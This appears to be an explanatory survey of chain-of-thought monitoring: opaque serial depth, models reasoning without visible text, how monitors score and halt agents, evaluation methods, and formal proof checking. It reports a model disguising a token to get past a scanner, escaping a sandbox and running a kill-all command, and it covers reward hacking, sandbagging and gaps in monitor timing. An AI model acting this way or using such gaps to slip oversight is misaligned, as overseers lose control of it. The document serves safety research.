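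The usual explanation for why models reason in readable language is pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. A network that has learned to use words as people do will, at first, also reason in them as people do. Later training keeps that reasoning readable less reliably, because reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards a chain of thought for leading to correct answers, even if people can't follow it.

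In experiments by He and colleagues, shuffling the sentences of a chain did not hurt the math models' performance, whereas shuffling its tokens hurt as much as erasing it. This small piece of evidence is consistent with the text carrying information as ordinary prose does, where a sentence can state a result on its own, but it is also consistent with a private code built from whole sentences.

### Opaque serial depth

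"Sufficiently difficult" is vague, and it would help to know how much a given network can compute before it has to write something down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), all at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure this. They use circuit depth because it depends only on the function that the network computes. The more obvious measure, the number of layers, depends on what one calls a layer. An attention operation does more in sequence than a single multiplication, and two engineers might divide the same network differently.

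Their circuits work with numbers rather than bits. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or it may apply a reasonably smooth function to a single number. Each gate counts as one step. The depth of a network f is then

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P),

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f and P over the paths from an input to an output. The longest path matters because gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time. The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without this condition, a gigantic lookup table with an entry for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything.

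A model makes many passes to generate text, so the researchers treat a whole run as one large circuit in which the output of each pass feeds later passes. They then mark the nodes that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between any readable node and the readable nodes it was computed from.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is intractable in general. But any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound, and the network's own sequence of operations is such a circuit. The bound comes from a depth-first search:

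1. Start at a readable node and trace back through every operation that contributed to it.
2. Add 1 for each operation on one or two numbers. For a sum of n numbers, add log₂ n, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on.
3. End each branch when it reaches another readable node.
4. Keep the longest total, repeat from every other readable node, and take the largest result.

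Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by their weights, all at once (1 step), adds the four products in two rounds (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.
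- The output multiplies four numbers by their weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, and it grows slowly with width. With 4,096 neurons per hidden layer instead of four, each of the two sums would take 12 rounds instead of 2, raising the total only to 29.

The researchers did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 family of open models, with T as the number of tokens in the text.

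| Model | Upper bound for T tokens | Maximum T | Bound at maximum T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 32,768 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 131,072 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 131,072 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 131,072 | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the bound for the largest model. Even at full length, the text accounts for only 340 of the 11,662 steps.

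For a standard transformer with L layers and D numbers per token in each layer, the bound grows at most in proportion to L(log T + log D). In each layer, sums over the D numbers contribute log D, and attention, which sums over the T tokens, contributes log T. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the bound, while a wider network or a longer prompt adds little. Recurrent networks and models that reason in activations can have far greater depth, so the choice of architecture matters a great deal for monitoring.

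A hand calculation can take several hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds from a model's code. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28 percent too high, mostly because it misses shortcuts that a person would notice. They also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each token. The program calculated 4,096 steps for this model, which has 11 billion parameters active at a time, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The text was much shorter for the mixture-of-experts model, but by the formula in the table, that explains only about 130 steps of the difference.

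The program needs only a model's design, so a company could report the depth before training begins. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wants AI companies to disclose how much reasoning their architectures allow outside the text. Its *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a more specific version of the measure for this purpose.

### What the bound does not settle

If the upper bound is correct, Gemma 3 27B can carry out at most 11,662 dependent steps in sequence between one token and the next. The bound errs on the side of caution, since the model may be capable of far fewer if training has not taught it to use all its depth. A step here is one operation on one or two numbers, which is very different from a step in a plan, and the definition gives no way to convert such operations into thoughts.

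Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result which suggests that planning needs depth. It concerns the problem of choosing a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed assumptions, no circuit whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem can solve it in general. But the result is about ever larger problems, so it doesn't rule out that a network could make a short plan, perhaps a dangerous one, in a single pass.

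The result depends even more on which nodes count as readable. Suppose Gemma 3 27B writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and nobody can make sense of them. Those tokens no longer count as readable, so they no longer interrupt the search, and the bound rises from 11,662 steps to about 11.7 million even though the network is unchanged.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no exact definition of readability but suggest two kinds of evidence for it. The first is whether a person, or a model standing in for one, can answer questions about the computation from the contents of the node. The questions should concern information that the node must contain, because otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the information was elsewhere. The second is the training history. A node is more likely to be readable if training pushed it toward imitating or pleasing people and few other incentives acted on it. They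 judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but expect this argument for readability to weaken if developers greatly scale up reasoning training. They also think that a developer who deliberately trained a transformer to hide messages in its text would eventually succeed.

Each readable token shows only part of the model's computation, so readable text is not necessarily an explanation. A chain of thought often does explain the answer, because models imitate people who write out their working, but opaque serial depth does not measure how well it does so. Another kind of model could have the same opaque serial depth and produce readable intermediate text that explains very little.

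### How much can current models do without writing?

A model's architecture sets its depth, and training determines how much of that depth it can use. The only way to find out how much is to test models with their chain of thought switched off.

Models do badly on some tasks when they don't write down their reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test in which each step requires the model to look something up and combine it with the result so far. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not complete more than six of these steps in one response without a chain of thought, but they managed many more with one.

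Other researchers express the limit as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure for long tasks. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied it to easy math problems that models had to answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months.

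Greenblatt got the human times in this measurement by having Opus 4.5, this time with reasoning, estimate how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. If the estimates are all too high or too low by the same factor, the 3.5-minute figure is off by that factor, but the doubling time is unaffected. Errors that vary with a problem's difficulty would distort both.

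If the horizon keeps doubling every nine months, it will reach an hour a little over three years after Opus 4.5. However, a single change of architecture could break the trend.

A horizon of 3.5 minutes can be consistent with a limit of six steps, because the time a person needs does not reliably indicate how many steps must happen in sequence. Someone might spend three minutes recalling a theorem and trying several cases, while a network can recall the theorem at once and try the cases in parallel. A network cannot shorten a chain of lookups this way, because each lookup depends on the previous one. The horizon in minutes therefore indicates which problems a model can solve silently, but only indirectly how long its silent reasoning is.

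### Better prediction, less need to write

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models. They used two proxies for monitorability instead of measuring it directly. One is no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it must answer without first writing any reasoning. The other is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on instruction. A model with high no-CoT capability has less need to put its reasoning where a monitor can read it.

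They found that no-CoT reasoning improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the network as it stands after pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens t₁, …, t_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces.

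During pretraining, the network makes each prediction in a single forward pass and cannot write out intermediate steps first. If a web page gives a multiplication and its result but no working, the network can predict the digits well only by doing the multiplication inside that pass. Human writing often gives a conclusion without the thinking behind it, so training a network to predict such text rewards computation inside the forward pass.

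draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. A correlation across models cannot isolate the cause, since a newer model usually differs from an older one in size, data and design as well. For monitoring, this may not matter much. Developers change all of these things in order to get better models, and no-CoT capability rises along with the rest.

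There is no sign that this will soon stop by itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal perplexity measurements and proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. The figures cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as an internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as confirmation that pretraining is still producing gains. If the link holds, each further gain makes the text a little less necessary. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

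Tests by the UK AI Security Institute point the same way. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, though this is disputed.

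### Which misbehavior needs long reasoning?

The argument from necessity applies to misbehavior that a model cannot work out without writing. Korbak and colleagues expect this to include many of the worst cases, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. A model that tries to copy its own weights to an outside server has to find the weights, obtain access, choose a route and keep the transfer out of the logs, and each step depends on what it found in the one before. If the model cannot work through the whole sequence without writing, some of its reasoning must pass through tokens, and if those tokens are readable, a monitor may detect the attempt.

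Other harmful acts need almost no reasoning once an agent has the authority to carry them out. An agent with access to a bank account can send money to the wrong recipient, and one that handles confidential files can paste a password into an email. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect the problem to grow as people entrust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

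A hard task can also include a harmful step that the model doesn't need to write down. For example, a coding agent might write 20,000 tokens of reasoning while moving a company's database to a new system, and deliberately leave out one access check. All of the written reasoning may be honest, and deciding to leave out the check may take only a single forward pass. A monitor would then find only competent engineering in the text. This would be consistent with the theorems about necessity, since the model did need the written reasoning to move the database.

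The argument doesn't cover tasks that a model can complete without a chain of thought, and the set of such tasks grows as models get better at working without one. Greenblatt's horizon is only a rough guide to which tasks these are. It comes from easy math problems, and at the horizon a model fails half the time, which is a poor success rate for a scheme that must not be noticed. A monitor may still catch misbehavior on these tasks, because many models write down their intentions even when they don't have to. But Korbak and colleagues caution that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety on such tasks, since the model could have done the harmful reasoning in its activations.

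## How does a chain-of-thought monitor work, and how much does it catch?

AI agents write far more reasoning than people can read, which is why the monitor is usually another language model. It works in a loop:

1. The monitored model writes a stretch of reasoning and usually proposes an action, such as running a command.
2. The software around the model copies this text to the monitor, along with the user's task and often the earlier actions and their results.
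3. The monitor looks for whatever its own prompt describes, for example attempts to get around a restriction, and returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. The software compares the score with one or more thresholds. A low score only goes into a log. A higher one sends the case to a more expensive monitor or to a person, and a very high one blocks the action or halts the run.
5. If the run continues, the model receives the result of its action, writes more reasoning, and the loop starts again.

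Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that fails its tests, and it proposes to edit one of the tests. The test may be wrong, so a monitor that sees only the edit has to guess whether it is a legitimate correction. If the agent has just written in its chain of thought that it can't find the bug and will make the test pass whatever the program does, a monitor that reads this has to guess much less.

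The best threshold depends on what happens when a score crosses it. Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 100 runs that contain cheating and 1,000 honest ones. At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor flags 70 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones. At 0.5, it flags 90 cheating runs and 50 honest ones. If an alarm only sends the run to a stronger monitor, the lower threshold is probably better, because the 40 extra false alarms only use more computing time. But if every alarm halts the run, 40 more people lose their work at the lower threshold, so the developer may prefer the higher one even though it misses 20 more cheating runs.

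### When the check happens

The strictest arrangement holds back every action until the monitor has scored the reasoning behind it. Let aᵢ be the i-th action, sᵢ the monitor's score for the run up to that point, and θ the threshold. The rule is then

aᵢ takes effect only if sᵢ ≤ θ.

As long as the monitor always returns a score, the software can enforce this safety property without exception.

The agent has to wait for each verdict, however. If a check takes three seconds and a run has 1,000 actions, the checks add 50 minutes. A developer can avoid this by letting the agent carry on while the monitor reads. If the halt then comes d actions late, the rule weakens to

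if sᵢ > θ, no action after aᵢ₊d takes effect.

The software can enforce this rule perfectly too, but the rule lets through up to d + 1 actions, including the one that set off the alarm. An agent that is slowly probing a network for weak points may achieve nothing in 20 more actions, but even d = 0 is too late to stop an email that contains a password. If the delay is measured in seconds, d has no fixed value unless something limits how fast the agent can act.

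OpenAI accepts this weaker guarantee in the monitoring it offers to companies that build on its models. Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the system reviews reasoning and actions asynchronously and can stop a conversation. By then an action may already have taken effect, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. The guide therefore advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. The result is a mixed design in which only a few dangerous actions wait for approval.

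Checking a run only after it has ended can't prevent anything in that run unless the software has held back all the output. It can still reveal what happened, so that the developer can repair the damage and change the model. Checking agents' runs this way can be a large job. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts containing their raw chains of thought, and many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. METR's small team had AI models do much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000, and had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. Afterward, the team still had doubts about whether the models' reports were truthful.

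### Plans spread over many actions

A monitor that judges each action separately can miss a plan made up of innocent-looking steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to fetch them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole string.

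The model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A CoT monitor would easily have caught this, and so would anyone reading the model's comments to its user, where it wrote the same thing.

After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones did, and OpenAI judged everything the new ones missed to be of low severity.

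That result is encouraging, but it isn't a detection rate, because the set was small and a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same action again. The "low severity" rating also partly reflects luck. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out before it ran.

### Early results on reward hacking

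Much of the early evidence for CoT monitoring concerned reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high reward in training without doing what the task intended. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported using a language model to monitor the chains of thought of a reasoning model in training, of the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. The chains of thought often contained explicit plans to subvert a task, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and the monitor could flag such runs effectively. The researchers also warned that strong training pressure on the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent.

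These models are now old, and "Let's hack" is easy for a monitor to notice. Still, the experiment established that a language model can monitor chains of thought, and that when models misbehave in real training runs, without anyone staging it, their reasoning may explicitly mention the misbehavior. A wider set of tests is needed to measure how well a monitor works on models with less explicit reasoning and on other kinds of misbehavior.

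### Three ways to test a monitor

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of 13 monitorability evaluations, with 24 environments, in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. These properties may be harmless, such as which theorem a model used in a proof.

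To score a monitor, the researchers need to know the right answer without relying on the chain of thought. They have three ways of getting it:

- An *intervention* evaluation changes one thing in the model's situation and tests whether the monitor can find out why the behavior changed. For example, the researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question that points to a particular answer. If the model starts to choose that answer, the monitor should find signs of the hint in its reasoning.
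- A *process* evaluation uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that one can solve only with certain theorems. Human experts list the possible paths, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.
- An *outcome-property* evaluation uses something that the researchers can establish from the model's output. For example, they set a coding task with tests that no honest program should be able to pass. If the model's program passes them all, it has presumably cheated, and the monitor has to predict this from the reasoning or the actions.

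The researchers score the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor with rates of 0.90 and 0.95, like the earlier one with its threshold at 0.5, scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags every run has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. One that never flags a run also scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because, if one run in a hundred is bad, a monitor that never flags a run is right 99 percent of the time.

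The score does not depend on how common misbehavior is, which makes tests easier to compare but can mislead someone who has to act on the alarms. If one run in a thousand is bad, the monitor that scores 0.855 raises about 55 false alarms for every bad run it catches.

### Did the hint make a difference?

Intervention evaluations have a difficulty that the other two types don't have. A model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint. To estimate how often the hint was responsible, Guan and colleagues run each question many times with the hint and many times without it. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is there, and p₀ the share when it isn't. The total effect of the hint, and the fraction of hinted answers that it accounts for, are

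TE = p₁ − p₀,  R = TE / p₁.

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 with it. Then TE is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and R is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the hint accounts for about 18 of the 24 answers. Because nobody can tell which 18, the researchers give the monitor a perfect true positive rate on this question if it flags any 18 or more of the 24.

The method fails when the hint has no real effect. Chance will still make p₁ larger than p₀ about half the time, and the original test kept every question on which this happened. It then penalized the monitor for failing to find an influence that didn't exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain how this distorted one of their own results. During a long reinforcement learning run, the hints had largely stopped working, and many of the supposed cases of sandbagging,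 or deliberate underperformance, were ordinary wrong answers. This made the monitorability of sandbagging seem to drop, as if the model were learning to hide what it was doing.

Their corrected method randomly splits the 30 runs of each kind into groups of 18 and 12. It keeps a question only if TE in the groups of 18 is more than 1.96 times its standard error, then computes the score from the groups of 12. Using the same runs for both steps would favor questions on which the effect looked large by chance, and the same chance variation would then bias the score. If fewer than 10 percent of the questions in a test pass, the researchers report no score for that test. Under this rule, the sandbagging test has no reliable score from about step 600 of the training run onward, and the apparent drop disappears.

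### Reasoning against actions alone

The main result of the 2025 evaluations is that, in almost every setting, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the actions and final outputs. OpenAI concludes that most of the leading reasoning models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. It tested models from other developers too, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Models tended to be easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

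Scores varied widely around the average. They were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy from a model's reasoning. Sycophancy is the tendency to please or agree with the user too much. The scores were low possibly because agreeing with someone takes hardly any reasoning, so little of it needs to appear in the text. A good average doesn't mean that the monitor will catch the particular misbehavior a developer is worried about.

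Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models did better when they had more time to think about what they were reading. When the monitored model was OpenAI's o4-mini, this extra thinking improved monitoring faster if the monitor could see the chain of thought than if it saw only actions and answers. A developer who doesn't fully trust its strongest model and has to monitor it with a weaker one can therefore compensate at least partly by giving the weaker model more computing power.

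The researchers also tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while keeping its original reasoning in the context. The monitor then read the new chain of thought as well. This improved its predictions, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. It helped less if the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies. The results are preliminary, and the researchers tried only a few kinds of question. A practical advantage of the method is that developers can reserve it for runs that already look suspicious.

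### Is it all there, and can anyone read it?

A chain-of-thought monitor can fail because the relevant information is missing from the chain of thought or because the monitor can't interpret it. In October 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating chains of thought directly for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same final output. A language model rates both using a fixed prompt. Developers can rate any chain of thought they already have, without planting a hint or waiting for the monitored model to misbehave.

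A chain of thought doesn't have to include every step of the computation for a monitor to follow it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that works through a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can do single-digit multiplication can still follow the reasoning.

Good ratings also don't protect against a model that is trying to conceal something. The coding agent that deliberately left out one access check could get high marks from a rater who didn't notice the gap. The ratings measure how readable a model's reasoning is when it has no reason to hide anything, and they are mainly useful for showing whether a change in training has made it less readable.

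### Why the scores are still unsettled

Outside researchers have criticized the OpenAI evaluations on several grounds, and some of the problems they raise seem hard to fix. Filtering out the ineffective hints can leave very few questions. It also leaves different questions for each model, because a hint that sways one model may not sway another. Two models' scores on the same set of math problems may therefore be based on almost entirely different problems.

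Much of the suite also doesn't test for misbehavior. Following a hint or solving an equation in a particular way is usually harmless, and a model that readily mentions a hint may be less likely to mention stealing a password. The outcome-property tests come closest to what a safety monitor has to do, but they depend on correct labels, which are difficult to get automatically. For the impossible coding tasks, the researchers take a known solution and demand one that is many times shorter or faster. If the known solution was longer or slower than necessary, a good programmer may be able to meet the demand without cheating. The honest solution is then labeled as cheating, and a monitor that correctly finds no cheating is scored as wrong.

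OpenAI acknowledges that the tests may not be realistic enough, that models may increasingly recognize them as tests, and that each one covers only one aspect of a model's reasoning. As alignment improves, there will also be fewer examples of misbehavior to test monitors on. The neutral tests would still work, but nobody knows how well they predict whether a monitor would catch a real attempt to cause harm.

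### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI nevertheless relies on monitoring for its own training runs and internal agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to more powerful, more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole session. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing the monitored models use.

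OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers as of late October: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. Running the probes first saves a great deal of computing, but even an excellent reader of reasoning can't catch a bad run that the probes don't forward. If the probes forward 90 percent of the bad runs and the later layers recognize 90 percent of those, the system catches 81 percent.

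Responding to a concern also takes time. In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system paged the safety, security and research teams. If they couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system of the same name then halts the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the process. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped. The next time the job requests more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because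 the permissions are held in a temporary store that may be slightly out of date, and OpenAI is working to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

These targets allow a little over an hour between the first sign of trouble and the halt if people have to make the decision. When the risk is high enough, the monitoring system can pause the job without waiting for them. Whether an hour is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results publicly on GitHub. A quick alert about its first attempts might have come in time to stop it. But a model that already has access to something valuable can do damage within the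 35 seconds.

A monitor can lag behind the model it is reading, which is one reason not to rely on monitoring alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes. Once its own staff are using a model, it shifts its emphasis to alignment tests and close monitoring, and for public release it adds protections against misuse. A sandbox the model can't escape reduces the danger of a slow monitor by limiting what the model can do before the monitor finishes reading.

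Outside the company, coverage depends on how a customer's software connects to OpenAI. For the models that the system covers, OpenAI can automatically stop a customer's agent only if the connection lets it recognize later requests as part of the same conversation. Some other connections produce alerts but no automatic stop, and OpenAI does not apply this monitoring to requests through its Chat Completions interface. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a review published by METR, found gaps in the company's internal monitoring as it stood in July 2026.

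## Can reasoning steps be checked by formal rules instead of by another model?

A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof completely, because every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed list. The program checks each line in turn and stops after the last one. A search for a proof, however, may go on forever if the statement has none, and no general procedure can tell for every statement of arithmetic whether a proof exists. The halting problem is therefore an obstacle to searching for proofs but not to checking them. If a language model delivered a formal proof with each answer, nobody would have to read its chain of thought or rely on a second model's judgment of it.

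### Checking answers instead of programs

The idea of checking each answer instead of verifying the program is much older than language models. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of program checkers. A checker C receives a program P and an input x. It may run P on other inputs and make random choices, and it must meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, C accepts the answer P(x) with high probability.
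- If P(x) is wrong, C rejects it with high probability.

A checker needs no information about how the program it checks works. Rūsiņš Freivalds's classic checker tests a program that multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and returns C. The checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB by the schoolbook method takes n³. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so after 20 independent rounds it passes less than once in a million.

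A certifying algorithm makes its answer easier to check by returning evidence with it. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues describe a user who supplies an input x, receives an output y and a certificate w, and checks that w proves y correct for x. Mehlhorn's talk of the same title gives the example of deciding whether two colors are enough to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The certificate is a coloring if the answer is yes, and a closed loop with an odd number of points if it is no, because two colors can't alternate all the way around such a loop. A few lines of code can check either certificate.

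Like a runtime monitor, this method covers only the runs that happen. But a valid certificate proves that the answer is right, which a classifier's score cannot do. The user has to trust only the checker, which may be small enough to prove correct.

### Proofs that need no trust in the model

AI-written mathematics is the strongest case for checking reasoning steps by formal rules. Mathematicians now write most formal proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release included only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according to the mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked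 in Lean* (Xena, 2026). OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

If a complete Lean proof passes the check, the theorem holds, even if the model guessed or copied the proof, or its chain of thought is missing, irrelevant, unreadable or false. Proof checking therefore replaces chain-of-thought monitoring entirely when the only question is whether the theorem is true.

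AI has also made such proofs much faster to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took around 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the theorem was the last one left on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalize.

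People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they intended. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is fairly harmless, since Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy is worse, because Lean will then accept a proof of something less interesting.

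For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does. Reading the formal statement can also take a lot of work. An AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and one blogger had not met anyone who had carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

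Lean's package registry includes Comparator, a tool that helps with part of this. The user supplies the statement, the names of the theorems and a list of permitted axioms, and the tool checks that the submitted code proves those theorems from those axioms. A person still has to read the statement but can ignore the proof.

The checker could also be wrong. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes two safeguards, a small trusted core called the kernel and the option to export proofs to independent checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner built one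 with a formal proof of its own correctness, and mathematicians used that checker in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The certificate covers only the theorem, not anything else the model may have done. A Lean file could contain a correct proof and also a command that wipes the disk. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

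### Turning prose into checkable steps

Most reasoning isn't mathematics, and models rarely write it in a formal language. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates ordinary chains of thought into a small formal language and checks as much of the result as possible by machine. It treats reasoning as a series of changes to a state (a list of variables and their values). Each step lists the earlier claims it depends on, may update the state, and produces a new claim.

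Suppose a robot at (3, 4) must reach a target beyond cell (5, 4) without entering that cell. The model reasons that the robot can move two cells east.

1. A language model reads only the task and extracts the starting facts, the assumptions and the constraints. Some constraints must hold in every state, such as "position ≠ (5, 4)", and others only at the end, such as "the robot is at the target".
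2. A second call to a language model reads the chain of thought and translates it into steps. A step can compute something, assume something, deduce something or conclude. The robot's move becomes the computation position = (3 + 2, 4).
3. Ordinary code checks that each step relies only on earlier claims, redoes the calculations, and tests every constraint that has the form of an executable expression. Here the arithmetic is correct, but the new position breaks the constraint.
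4. A language model audits what the code can't evaluate, mainly assumptions, deductions in natural language, and whether the conclusion follows. For a deduction, it sees the premises, the claimed rule and the result, and judges only that step.
5. If any check fails, the original model receives a report that names the faulty step and tries again, up to five times.

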